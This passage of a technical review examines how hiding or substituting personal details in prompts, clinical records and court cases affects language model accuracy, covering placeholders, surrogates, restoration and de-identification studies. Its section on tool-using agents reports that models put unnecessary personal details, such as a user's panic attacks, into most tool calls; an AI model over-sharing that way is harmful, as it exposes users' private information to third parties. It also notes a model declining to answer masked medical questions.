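| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 79.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 75.3 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 97.2 |
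| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 | 12.0 | 18.1 | 91.7 |
| Exaone Deep (32B) | 60.4 | 17.4 | 22.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3 | 11.0 | 69.7 | 32.1 |

Most personal details in ordinary prompts are apparently unnecessary, at least for the better models of 2025. The types of detail they can do without fit the pattern in the previous section. In one of the two sets of conversations, GPT-5 could do without 94% of names and 96% of organizations, but only 78% of dates and times and 69% of places.

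Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models tolerate more hiding. The result for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, supports this strongly, but the results for the other eight support it only loosely. Exaone Deep, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, needed more details than Qwen2.5-7B, and Claude Sonnet 4 needed slightly more on open-ended prompts than its predecessor. The result for Qwen2.5-0.5B may also exaggerate its need for details, because a model whose answers vary a lot will fail many of GPT-4o's checks even when the missing detail was irrelevant.

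The MedQA result is hard to believe as a finding about medicine. Of the 976 details in those questions, 743 were health information, and GPT-5 could do without 709 of them. A question would then read like "A [AGE1] [GENDER1] comes to the clinic with [HEALTH_INFORMATION1]", which leaves little to diagnose. GPT-5 may have recognized the questions, since MedQA has been available online for years, or worked backwards from the answer options. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future studies consider contamination, meaning test questions in the training data. Until someone rules it out, the result does not show that a clinic can hide a patient's symptoms and still get a sound diagnosis.

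Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do without only 71% of the MedQA details, compared with 89% for the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. It may have lost points for cautiously declining to choose a diagnosis when the symptoms were missing, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to choose an answer in the masked book-swapping puzzles.

On CaseHOLD, GPT-5 did not need 397 of the 402 details, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not need any of them. Most of the details were names, organizations, places and dates, and a question about a legal rule rarely depends on who the parties were. The high figures are therefore easier to believe here, although the models may have memorized these questions too.

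### Can a model tell what it needs?

A usable filter has to choose what to hide without trying every version on the model that will answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked the models to pick an action for each detail in advance. The models chose poorly, mostly because they hid too little. On MedQA, GPT-4.1 chose to generalize 98% of the details, although the search had found that tags were enough for 97%. GPT-5 chose tags for 55%, although the search had found them enough for 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 chose to keep 71% of the details unchanged.

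Generalizations also reveal more than tags do. Two other models correctly guessed 5.6% to 14.9% of the original details that had been generalized, depending on the dataset, and 2.7% to 7.7% of those replaced with tags.

But some of these "mistakes" look sensible. The details that Claude Sonnet 4 chose to keep were mainly symptoms and test results, which a doctor would want too. The scoring counts this as oversharing only because GPT-5 had answered without them, possibly from memory. The search also doesn't always find the true minimum. On some open-ended prompts, a model's own choices hid more than the search did and still led to a good answer.

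The details a prompt can do without depend on the task as well as the model, so one fixed list of details to hide will suit few tasks well. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite an anonymizing model's instructions for each task, keeping the versions that scored best on privacy and usefulness. They report better trade-offs between the two than existing methods on all five of their datasets. This approach requires example texts and a way to score them. A hospital with thousands of similar letters may have both, but a person typing a one-off question does not.

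### Do stronger models need fewer details or lose more without them?

Deußer and colleagues concluded that masking hurts stronger models more, while Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models can manage with fewer details. The experiments measured different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

Deußer and colleagues masked everything that looked like a name or a date, including "Earth" and some of the answer options, and measured how far accuracy fell. Zhou and colleagues measured how much could be hidden without lowering accuracy. They instructed their software to flag only information about a real, private person, and their search put back any detail that the answer needed.

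The choice of questions matters too. Zhou and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if all nine models, including the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, had answered the original correctly five times out of five. These questions were easy for GPT-5, so it had ability to spare when details were removed. They were near the limit of what the smallest model could do, and some of its correct answers were probably lucky. Repeating each question five times does little to rule out luck, because the team used a setting at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

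A made-up example shows how both findings can hold for the same two models. Out of 100 questions, a strong model answers 90 correctly and a weak one answers 40, all of which the strong model also gets right. Masking every name makes 20 questions impossible to answer, including 18 that the strong model had answered correctly and 8 that the weak one had. The strong model therefore loses more points, as in the study by Deußer and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues would discard the 60 questions that the weak model got wrong, which include 10 of the strong model's 18 losses. On the remaining 40, their search would leave the necessary details visible, so neither model would lose points, and the strong one could probably manage with fewer details.

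The second kind of experiment is closer to the choice people face when deciding whether to mask a prompt, because nobody has to hide a word like "Earth". But it tests a perfect filter, which hides nothing the task needs. Ordinary software hides some of those details, so the losses in the previous section are a better guide to its effects.

### Placeholders or surrogates

Zhou and colleagues compared placeholders with generalizations but not with surrogates. Jathanna favors surrogates, arguing that an invented name keeps a sentence intact where "[PERSON]" would break it. His program, SurrogateShield, runs on the user's computer and replaces each sensitive detail with an invented value of the same type, including card numbers that pass the usual check-digit test. It also keeps two copies of the conversation, one with the real details for the user and one with surrogates for the model. Without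 the second copy, the program would send the real details from earlier messages along with each new one.

The main evidence that surrogates are more useful is the gap in similarity scores from the previous section (94.85% for surrogates against 81.59% for Presidio's placeholders). The measure, BERTScore, matches each word of the original query with the most similar word in the altered one, and "Ashley Wise" is more similar to "Sarah Mitchell" than "[PERSON]" is. Surrogates would therefore score higher even if the model's answers were worse. The two conditions also used different detection software, so part of the gap may come from Presidio flagging every date.

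A query can score well and still produce a useless answer, even though Jathanna calls the score a lower bound on usefulness. One of his test queries asks which pharmacies are open near an address in Tempe, Arizona. With an invented address in another state, the query would read just as well, but the answer would list pharmacies in the wrong state. SurrogateShield avoids this by keeping the street and shifting the house number by two to eight. This helps the user but still reveals their approximate location to the model's provider. The leak test would miss that disclosure because it checks only for complete values that appear word for word.

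For queries that mention sensitive topics such as domestic violence, the program replaces the whole address. Someone who gives their address and asks for the nearest shelter could receive a list of shelters in the wrong city. Restoring the user's real street in the answer would then make the list look right.

To test privacy, Jathanna asked Claude Haiku to recover the original details from 100 altered queries. It recovered 3 of 196 values (1.53%) from the versions with placeholders and none from those with surrogates. The three were two places and a name. Jathanna's explanation, that a placeholder marks exactly where to guess, is plausible, but three recoveries are too few to establish a difference. If the methods were equally safe, all three would come from the same method one time in four.

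Neither placeholders nor surrogates stop personal details from leaking when the software fails to detect them. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, used the same detector with placeholders and with two kinds of surrogates, and 24.9% of the personal details leaked in each case. Surrogates do make a missed real name harder to spot, because it appears among invented names instead of placeholders.

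Their experiments also show why more natural text can be less useful for training. They trained small models to find personal details in documents and tested them on unaltered text. Models trained on original documents had an F1 score of 0.960, those trained on random surrogates 0.656, and those trained on placeholders zero, presumably because the last group had learned to look for tags. In a smaller experiment, surrogates written by a language model read more naturally than random ones but led to a lower score, 0.346 against 0.506, because they were less varied.

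An early version of that surrogate writer made a worse mistake. It copied an example from its instructions and replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with the same name, "Alice Johnson". A document that mentioned all three people would then have appeared to mention only one.

Surrogates are a reasonable choice for names that the answer only has to repeat. A visible placeholder is safer for ages, places, dates and diagnoses, which a model may use in its reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that invented health details did more damage than missing ones, and a placeholder such as [AGE_1] can at least lead to a question about the patient's age.

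### Getting the original details back

If restoration works, the user never sees most placeholders. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured how often restoration works in Russian and UK English. Two small open models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, each wrote a summary and a reply letter for 190 masked documents per language. The documents were all synthetic and included contracts and medical discharge summaries. Beskorovainyi developed the main program tested, pii-roundtrip, but published the final test documents and judging rules before the run.

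In English, restoration almost always worked. The program recognized all 65 placeholders that the models had altered. Only one placeholder in 760 answers was scored as a failure, and that turned out to be a scoring error.

Such good results depend on software that tolerates small changes to the placeholders. For example, models drop a bracket or add a word, turning [ADDRESS_1] into [YOUR_ADDRESS_1]. Another program, pii-guard, uses longer tags that resemble HTML. When Gemma left a slash out of 29 of these tags in one answer, pii-guard restored none of them, but a more tolerant program restored all 29.

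No program can restore a placeholder that the model has dropped. With pii-guard's own instructions, Qwen used no placeholders in 25 of 40 answers, describing the details in words or leaving them out. The restoration rate doesn't count such answers because they contain nothing to restore, so a tool can score 100% even if many of its letters leave out the client's name.

Models also invent placeholders. Qwen did so 85 times in the Russian answers and 21 times in the English ones, while Gemma never did. A typical case was [ORG_2] in a reply to a certificate that named only one organization. The key has no entry for it, so the user receives a letter addressed to "[ORG_2]", an error they will at least notice.

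Wrong names are harder to notice. The ending of a Russian name depends on its role in the sentence, so the program has to adapt each name as it restores it. It restored only about 95% of Russian name placeholders correctly, and roughly a quarter of the Russian answers contained at least one mistake. The most common mistake was a wrong form of a surname, such as the plural "Kharitony" for a man called Kharitonov. An earlier version of the scoring counted these plurals as correct, which would have put accuracy at 99.8% or higher.

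The most dangerous error occurred in an early version of the program, which gave people with the same surname the same placeholder. A landlord and a tenant became one party to the contract, and restoration could put the wrong person's name in the answer. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because a user is unlikely to notice it. His restoration score would not detect it either, since it checks only that the right name appears somewhere in the text.

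Surrogates can be hard to convert back to the original text because they look like ordinary words. If "Ashley Wise" stands for the user, a program that replaces every "Ashley" will also corrupt a mention of Ashley County. Jathanna's program therefore looks for parts of a name only if the full name is absent from the answer. In a letter that begins "Dear Ashley Wise" and later says "Ms Wise", it would restore the user's name in the greeting but leave "Ms Wise" unchanged.

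Beskorovainyi took these measurements only on small models. The larger models that most people use through a provider may copy placeholders more faithfully.

### When the model acts through tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as an email account, a calendar or a map service, and many tools need real values. An email program cannot deliver a message to [EMAIL_1]. A call that uses a surrogate may succeed but do the wrong thing. A weather service that receives "Bristol" instead of "Leeds" returns a correct forecast for the wrong city, and a message to an invented address could reach a stranger. Software therefore has to restore the real details before each tool call as well as in the final answer, and mask whatever the tool returns before the model reads it.

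This arrangement could repair some of the losses described in the previous section. For the masked late fee, the model could write the formula, and a calculator on the user's own computer could fill in the real amount and dates.

However, once software restores a detail for an outside tool, the company that runs the tool receives it. Agents also tend to send more than the tool needs. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gave 20 everyday requests to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained at least one unnecessary personal detail. All three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks when asked to email a manager about a day off. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced the share of calls with unnecessary details to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

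Before an agent sends a tool call, ToolMinimize compares the contents with the tool's description of its inputs and removes, generalizes, replaces or shortens what the tool doesn't need. To measure the benefit, Li and Xu score each unnecessary detail by multiplying its sensitivity, from 1 to 4, by a factor for how far the user can trust the recipient. The factor ranges from 0.2 for software on the same device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement. For example, an agent might send a weather service the name (4), street (3) and ZIP code (3) of a cancer hospital in New York, for a total score of 10. Replacing all three with "New York, NY" lowers the score to zero without changing the forecast.

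On 307 calls by the same three models, this reduced the total cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. Every rewritten call was valid, meaning only that it had the right format and kept the inputs marked as necessary. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The four failures were all map requests from which the program had removed the address. A request for directions to a clinic has to identify the clinic, so no rewriting can hide it without sending the user somewhere else.

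The performance loss also reflects only the details that the program detects, and its standard form found just 44% of direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. The program also leaves the body of an email unchanged, because an email tool needs one. An optional step uses GPT-4o to decide which details in the body the task requires. This step would have hidden the panic attacks from the manager, but it discloses them to GPT-4o's provider.

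Even without that step, the agent's own model receives everything the user typed, because ToolMinimize alters only the calls the model has already written. Keeping details from the model's provider would require masking the prompt too, and Li and Xu did not test agents on masked prompts.

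## Patient records: coding, extraction and clinical detail after de-identification

A hospital may de-identify records before training a model on them or before giving them to a trained model as input. The same mistake does far more damage in the second case. Suppose 10,000 notes mention Parkinson's disease, and the de-identification software mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname and redacts it in 100 of them. A model trained on the notes can still learn from the other 9,900. But if a doctor asks a model whether one of the 100 affected patients can take metoclopramide, an anti-sickness drug that can make Parkinson's worse, the note the model receives doesn't mention the disease.

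### Training on altered records

Most of the published evidence is about training, and much of it comes from small models that label text rather than write it. In *Closing the Gap*, Lange, Adel and Strötgen (2020) studied concept extraction (finding and labelling medical terms such as drug names) in Spanish case reports. They replaced each identifier with an unnumbered placeholder for its type, then trained and tested a small neural network on every combination of original and altered text.

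| Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 89.7 |
| Original | Placeholders | 89.6 |
| Placeholders | Original | 89.6 |
| Placeholders | Placeholders | 90.0 |

Lange and colleagues conclude that de-identification helps slightly, probably because it makes the input more uniform by replacing hundreds of surnames with one label. That is plausible, but a gain of 0.3 points is too small to establish it, especially as they trained each model three times and reported only the best run. On English records, a model trained on original text scored 88.1 on originals and 88.0 on versions with placeholders.

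A hospital may also receive a model trained elsewhere on altered records and use it on its own unaltered records. Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022) tested this in *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, using seven ways of altering the training text, six datasets and five kinds of task. The table gives the change in score, in percent, for three of the datasets.

| Change to the training text | Smoking status | Obesity and related diseases | Medication details |
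| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiers replaced with "XXXX" | +1.4 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| All numbers masked | +0.3 | −0.6 | −5.1 |
| Medical terms replaced with synonyms | +0.2 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Nearly all words replaced with synonyms | −8.3 | −9.0 | −9.7 |
| Words swapped throughout the record | −5.5 | −5.1 | −25.1 |
| Four records merged into one | −7.3 | −37.0 | not tested |

No technique was best for every task. Masking numbers had little effect on identifying smoking status, but it hurt the extraction of medication details because it hid the doses. Merging records made them the hardest to trace back to the originals but lowered scores the most.

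Both studies may understate how much hiding real identifiers harms performance, because their "original" texts contained few or none. The Spanish case reports and the English discharge summaries used for the smoking and obesity tasks contained invented identifiers, so the experiments mostly compared placeholders with surrogates. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues also used two datasets of sentences from MIMIC-III, a collection of American intensive-care records that its publishers had already redacted. Running the de-identification software on one of these raised the score by a statistically significant 1.6%, although the software could have found little there except identifiers the publishers had missed and harmless words. Gains and losses of about this size are therefore hard to attribute to privacy protection.

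*End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) compared two versions of BERT, a small language model that researchers often use to classify text. The study used real records from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. One version had been trained on about 2.8 billion words of unaltered records, and the other on the same records with surrogates in place of identifying details. The team then trained both versions for five tasks, using either unaltered examples or examples pseudonymized by one of two programs. They repeated each combination ten times, producing 300 models.

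One task was to assign diagnosis codes to patients with digestive diseases. The F1 score was 0.821 without pseudonymization, and 0.825 or 0.832 with pseudonymization at both stages of training. Across all tasks, 126 of 150 comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. No model trained with pseudonymization at both stages did significantly worse than one trained without any.

Ten repetitions may be too few for a small but real loss to reach statistical significance. On a task of finding diagnoses and judging how certain they were, full pseudonymization with the weaker program lowered the score from 0.686 to 0.663. Vakili and colleagues also tested the models on text altered in the same way as their training examples, so the results don't show how well these models would work on a hospital's unaltered notes.

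Their surrogates matched the original details unusually closely, which probably helped. The software replaced a woman's name with another woman's name and a town with another in the same county. It changed ages by a few years and moved dates by one or two weeks.

### Why training costs so little, and when it doesn't

Identifiers make up a small part of a medical record. In the Swedish records, they were about 1.6% of the words, ranging from 1.0% in physiotherapists' notes to 2.2% in discharge notes. The correct answer also rarely depends on them. For example, the code for gallstones is the same whatever the patient's name. When the software hides a medical term by mistake, the model can usually learn the term from other records. An earlier Swedish study cited by Vakili and colleagues found that de-identification affected only 1% of clinical terms.

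Training on altered text reduces performance much more when the task is to find the identifiers. In another Swedish experiment that they cite, recall fell from 85% to 50% when software trained on pseudonymized notes was used on real ones. Sadani and Kumar's models had the same difficulty after training on surrogates or placeholders.

Small datasets are also vulnerable. In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 102 notes from a Dutch intensive care unit, in which identifiers made up 0.83% of the words. They trained models to recognize drugs and disorders, and to decide whether a drug had caused a disorder or was treating it. They tested all the models on the original text.

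| Training notes | F1 for drugs and disorders | F1 for the relation between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Masked by entity-recognition software | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Masked by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The entity-recognition software was not trained on clinical notes, and it probably hid many of the drugs and disorders that the models were supposed to learn. The team could train only on the labelled terms that survived masking, and a set of 102 notes contains few other examples of a term that was masked. The rise from 0.91 to 0.97 after masking by a language model is unlikely to be a real benefit, and suggests that scores on such a small test set vary by several points regardless of masking.

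Miranda and colleagues also tried differential privacy, a family of methods that add random noise to put a mathematical limit on what the result reveals. Their method replaced words throughout the notes with random alternatives, preferably of similar meaning. When the notes weren't masked first, the best scores were 0.48 for drugs and disorders and 0.32 for relations. This lowered performance far more than masking a few identifiers did, because the method changes medical words as readily as names.

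### Reading altered records

*Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (Bao, Feng and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when models read altered records without special training. The team gave 250 Spanish case reports to three small models, two versions of Qwen 3.5 and one of Gemma 4. The reports came with codes from ICD-10, an international classification that groups diseases into chapters, such as infections or diseases of the nervous system. For each of eight chapters, the models had to decide whether the patient had a diagnosis in it. They also had to identify the patient's sex and age group.

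They compared three ways of altering the reports. Guardian Layer, a commercial program, inserted realistic surrogates. Faker, a free program for generating false data, inserted surrogates, including random ages. Redaction replaced the details with asterisks. The table gives the range of changes across the three models, in percentage points.

| Method | Diagnosis | Sex | Age group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
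| Guardian Layer | −0.2 to +0.5 | 0.0 to +0.8 | −2.4 to +2.0 |
| Faker | −0.4 to +0.2 | −1.2 to +0.4 | −23.0 to −14.1 |
| Redaction | −0.3 to 0.0 | −6.5 to −0.4 | −7.3 to −5.2 |

Diagnosis accuracy hardly changed, but the models often got the age group wrong, particularly with random ages. A false value did more damage than a missing one, as with the invented health details in the study by Liu and colleagues. When the age is missing, words such as "retired" or "at primary school" may still indicate the age group. The large drop in accuracy for sex under redaction came from the larger Qwen model, while the other two models lost 0.4 points.

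An average over many questions can hide this kind of damage. Suppose a model fills in ten fields for each patient and gets each field right 90% of the time. If replacing real ages with random surrogates lowers its accuracy on the age field to 70% and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average falls only to 88%, but the recorded age is now wrong for three patients in ten. If another program uses that field to calculate doses for children, the accuracy of the age field is the figure to check.

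The test also removed less than complete de-identification would. Guardian Layer replaced only 52% of the labelled identifiers in these reports, and about 40% of the labelled ages across all the study's datasets. The team redacted only the details that Guardian Layer had replaced, so many of the redacted reports must still have stated the patient's age. Hiding every age would probably have caused a drop of more than seven points.

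The diagnosis result is reassuring for broad categories of disease, but it comes from small models, and hospitals have to record exact codes, which are much more specific than chapters. The models may also have seen the reports in training, because the reports have been public for years. Results on medical exam questions have the same problem.

The team works for Custodian Labs, which sells Guardian Layer, but published results unfavorable to the product, including the low share of identifiers it replaced. Two team members examined 197 of Guardian Layer's surrogates by hand and agreed that 45 were defective. Twelve of these contradicted the rest of the document, for example about the patient's sex or age.

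Changing a person's name from one mention to the next seems to affect extraction less than it affects the puzzles about swapped objects. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) compared surrogates that stayed the same throughout a note, changed at every mention, or changed about half the time. Varying the names makes it harder to pick out a real one that the de-identification software missed. The paper reports that newer models extracted information about equally well from all three versions, while older extraction software sometimes did worse.

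This makes sense if the necessary information is in one sentence, such as "Ms Hart is taking warfarin." Summarizing the whole record is riskier, because a model might treat two names for the same patient, such as Ms Hart and Ms Boyd, as two people. The evidence that the versions are equivalent is also weak. For one set of models, Osborne and colleagues relied on a test of whether the scores follow a normal distribution, which cannot show that the scores are equal.

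### Diseases, jobs and dates

*Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 18 early programs and described what researchers lose when they work with de-identified records. Some losses are mistakes, such as when a program hides a diagnosis or a medication. Researchers also lose the order of events, the season, the patient's occupation, the place, and the exact age of anyone over 89, because the rules or the software treat these details as identifying.

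De-identification software may mistake the names of diseases named after doctors, such as "Alzheimer" or "Crohn", for people's surnames and hide them. If it replaces names with surrogates, it may produce a disease that does not exist, such as "Lindqvist's disease". Vakili and colleagues cite evidence that BERT-based software makes this mistake less often than older programs. They also warn that a program with poor precision could replace a word like "fracture" with a false name or place.

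A patient's occupation can be as informative as a symptom. A chronic cough may have a different cause in a stonemason, who has breathed in silica dust for years, than in a teacher. Safe Harbor does not list occupations among the details to remove, but Osborne and colleagues' program replaces them anyway. If it replaced "stonemason" with "teacher", a model would lose that clue to the cause of the cough.

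Dates are harder to handle because Safe Harbor permits only the year. If every date becomes [DATE], a model often can't tell whether a rash appeared before or after the patient started a drug. Some programs move all the dates in a patient's record by the same random number of days, as Meystre and colleagues describe. This preserves the order of events and the time between them, such as when a patient walks through a forest, gets a spreading rash and later has a swollen knee.

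| Event | Real date | All dates moved by 200 days | Each date moved separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk in the forest | 12 June 2024 | 29 December 2024 | 26 June 2024 |
| Rash | 22 June 2024 | 8 January 2025 | 8 June 2024 |
| Swollen knee | 30 August 2024 | 18 March 2025 | 6 September 2024 |

With the shared offset, the rash still appears 10 days after the walk, and the swollen knee 69 days after the rash. This sequence fits Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. But ticks are much more active in June than in late December, so the false season makes the correct diagnosis look less likely. In the last column, the separate offsets are only one or two weeks, so the season is still summer, but the rash now appears before the walk that caused it.

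A large date offset also separates an illness from events at the time. Moving a record back by 200 days would turn a cough in mid-April 2020 into one in late September 2019, before Covid-19 was identified.

Shifting all dates by the same one or two weeks would usually keep the intervals and the season, but it would leave only a few possible real dates. Stating the real month beside the shifted date would restore the season, but Safe Harbor doesn't allow it. The offset must also be the same in all of a patient's documents. Osborne and colleagues' program treats each document separately, so the time between an admission note and a follow-up letter could change.

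### Measuring the loss of clinical detail

Studies of de-identification software rarely measure what happens to the medical content. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, surveyed studies that used large language models for de-identification and found only one that measured this.

They also found that the usual scores are hard to compare across studies. With no examples in its instructions, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.58 in one study and 0.99 in another, although both used the same American collection. Two studies reported only accuracy, which is nearly meaningless when identifiers are rare. In the 2,000 American discharge summaries that Aghakasiri and colleagues used, about 4.7% of the words were identifying, so a program that hid nothing would be 95.3% accurate.

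A computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 wrongly hidden words for each of three programs to find out how much these errors matter. The table covers 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists in Alberta, Canada. Its last column scales the sample results up to all the wrongly hidden words.

| Program | Words wrongly hidden | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | Estimated total relevant |
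| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2,404 | 89 | 430 |
| Deidentify, adapted | 18,485 | 22 | 810 |
| ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 14 | 830 |

Aghakasiri and colleagues emphasize that Llama had the most clinically relevant mistakes in its sample. But Llama made far fewer mistakes overall, so it probably removed about half as many relevant words as the other programs, or two per letter instead of four. These estimates are rough, since the sample for ClinicalBERT with Presidio had 14 relevant words and its total could plausibly be anywhere from 500 to 1,400. Most of the words the two older programs wrongly removed were details of doctors and clinics, which the team had decided not to count as identifiers.

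At least half of the words that each program wrongly hid in the American discharge summaries were clinically relevant. Physicians judged that 68% to 87% of the relevant removals, depending on the program and the dataset, could affect diagnosis or treatment. One relevant removal was the loss of "stop" from "stop smoking".

Reviewing words by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The one earlier study had used a model to predict ICD-10 codes from the text before and after de-identification, and then measured the overlap:

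> J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A is the set of codes predicted from the original text, B is the set predicted from the altered text, and J is the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the codes predicted from the original are for diabetes, gout and hypertension, and those predicted from the altered text are only for diabetes and hypertension, J is 2/3.

Aghakasiri and colleagues object that many important changes leave the codes the same. For example, the codes may stay the same when "stop smoking" becomes "smoking", or when a test result or family history is lost. Their alternative, called CIRE, splits the original and de-identified versions into matching pieces of 20 words or word fragments and uses Llama 3.3 to check whether each piece has lost or changed any clinical meaning. The score is the share of pieces whose clinical meaning is unchanged.

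They compared both measures with human judgments of 20 notes. On the Canadian letters, the correlation with the human labels was 0.78 for CIRE and −0.34 for code overlap, so code overlap tended to be lower when the text had kept more of its meaning. On the American summaries, the correlations were 0.40 for CIRE and 0.04 for code overlap. CIRE is clearly better but still unreliable. In development tests on the Canadian letters, it detected 54% to 71% of the harmful changes. On the American summaries that Llama had redacted, 64 of its 72 alarms were false.

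CIRE also misses most damage to the timeline, because its instructions to the model count masking a date as a clinical change only if it removes the year of birth. One example in those instructions is a patient who tested positive on 13 May 2001 and had a fever on 13 April 2013. After masking, the patient "was tested positive on [DATE], and had fever on [DATE]", which the instructions count as no clinical change. But a reader of the masked version could easily think that the infection caused the fever, when almost 12 years separated them. A record can therefore get a high CIRE score even if masking has removed every interval and season.

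### Identifiers that the software misses

Some hospitals run a second program over de-identified records to catch what the first one missed. Bao and colleagues' main experiment tested whether surrogates interfere with this second check. They ran 11 detection programs on 1,750 documents before and after Guardian Layer replaced details with surrogates. Average recall on those details was 75.9% for the originals and 74.7% for the surrogates. The change ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 2.8, depending on the program, but most software apparently detects surrogates about as well as real identifiers.

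On the original documents, the 11 programs found 75.9% of the details that Guardian Layer later replaced, but only 59.3% of those it left in place. For dates, the figures were 83.5% and 43.0%. Different programs tend to miss the same details, so a second program is less likely to find the ones Guardian Layer missed, which are the ones the hospital needs it to find. Some of the details left in place, such as general place names, were of a kind that Guardian Layer is not always meant to hide.

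De-identification software also protects some patients less well than others. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained detection models on English-language hospital notes with typical American identifiers. They then replaced the names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers with ones typical of speakers of five other languages. The table gives recall, and its middle column is for a version of BERT trained on a mixture of identifiers that included none from the group in question.

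| Identifiers | BERT, American training | BERT, mixed training | Llama 3.3 (70B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandarin | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Bengali | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

On American identifiers, the first version of BERT had a recall of 0.99. In a note with 40 identifying words, that would leave fewer than one visible on average, while a recall of 0.75 would leave ten. When a name is missed, the patient loses privacy, and the model that reads the note may associate the name with an ethnic group. Zambare and colleagues found that recall for men's and women's names differed by less than five percentage points for almost all the models.

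Llama treated the groups more equally, but on the American-style notes its precision was 0.75, compared with 0.99 for BERT, so it hid more harmless text. It processed about 10 words per second, while BERT processed about 2,000. For a hospital with many records, training a small model on more varied identifiers is therefore the more practical fix. But the near-perfect scores in the middle column may be too high, because Faker generated the identifiers for both training and testing and has only a small stock of them for some languages.

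## Court rulings and contracts with the parties hidden

The parties' names rarely affect a legal question, which helps explain why GPT-5 needed almost none of the personal details in the CaseHOLD questions about court rulings. But software that hides names often also hides dates, places and amounts, which many cases depend on.

### The details that decide a case

Suppose a country gives buyers three years from delivery to sue over faulty goods. Halden Kitchens delivered an oven to Mr Ortega on 14 May 2021. He noticed a fault on 2 February 2023 and sued on 3 June 2024. The three years ended on 14 May 2024, so he sued 20 days too late.

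In the masked text, the oven arrived on [DATE_1], the fault appeared on [DATE_2] and the buyer sued on [DATE_3]. A model can explain the three-year rule but can't apply it. Keeping only the years doesn't help, because the time from a delivery in 2021 to a lawsuit in 2024 could be anywhere from just over two years to almost four.

Moving every date by the same number of days preserves the interval but can put the case under a different law. Suppose the country extended the period to four years for goods delivered from 1 July 2021. If the software moves all the dates forward by 60 days, the delivery falls on 13 July 2021, and the late claim appears to be in time.

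A safer replacement is the interval, such as "The buyer sued three years and 20 days after delivery." But whoever writes this has to know that the limitation period starts at delivery. If it started when the buyer noticed the fault, the relevant interval would be 16 months, and he would have sued in time.

Numbered placeholders distinguish the parties but do not show their roles. Suppose [PERSON_1] complained to [PERSON_2] about damp, and [PERSON_2] then ended the lease. This could be a landlord evicting a tenant who complained, or a tenant leaving after a landlord blamed them for the damp. Labels such as [TENANT] and [LANDLORD] remove the ambiguity without identifying anyone. Places and amounts also matter, because the country determines which law applies and the size of a claim may determine which court can hear it.

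Names matter in some cases. If a bankrupt man sold his van cheaply to someone with the same surname, a careful reader would ask whether they were related. Doctors' names can matter too. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), who compiled *Pile of Law*, a large collection of legal texts, found a physician's name in about 26% of decisions on US federal employees' injury claims but in only 0.36% of decisions on veterans' benefits. They attribute the difference to fraud by doctors, which is more common in workers' compensation and gives the public a reason to know the doctors' names.

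Some legal datasets hide identities selectively. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) introduces a test of predicting prosecutors' decisions. Its case files omit names, identity numbers, precise addresses and dates of birth, but keep amounts, time expressions, charges and procedural events word for word. Omitting dates of birth could still remove important information, because a suspect's date of birth may show that they were too young to prosecute.

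Loiseau and colleagues judged the usefulness of anonymized European court cases by how similar they were in meaning to the originals, a measure that would miss most of these losses.

### Human rights cases

*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on masked court cases, though its models are now very old. The researchers collected about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and used models to predict, from the facts of each case, whether the court had found any violation. They trained and tested each model once on the original text and once on a version in which type labels replaced names and other details, so that "Kharkiv" became LOCATION.

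| Model | F1, original | F1, masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier based on words and short phrases | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| BiGRU-Att, a neural network | 79.5 | 78.9 |
| HAN, a neural network | 80.5 | 80.2 |
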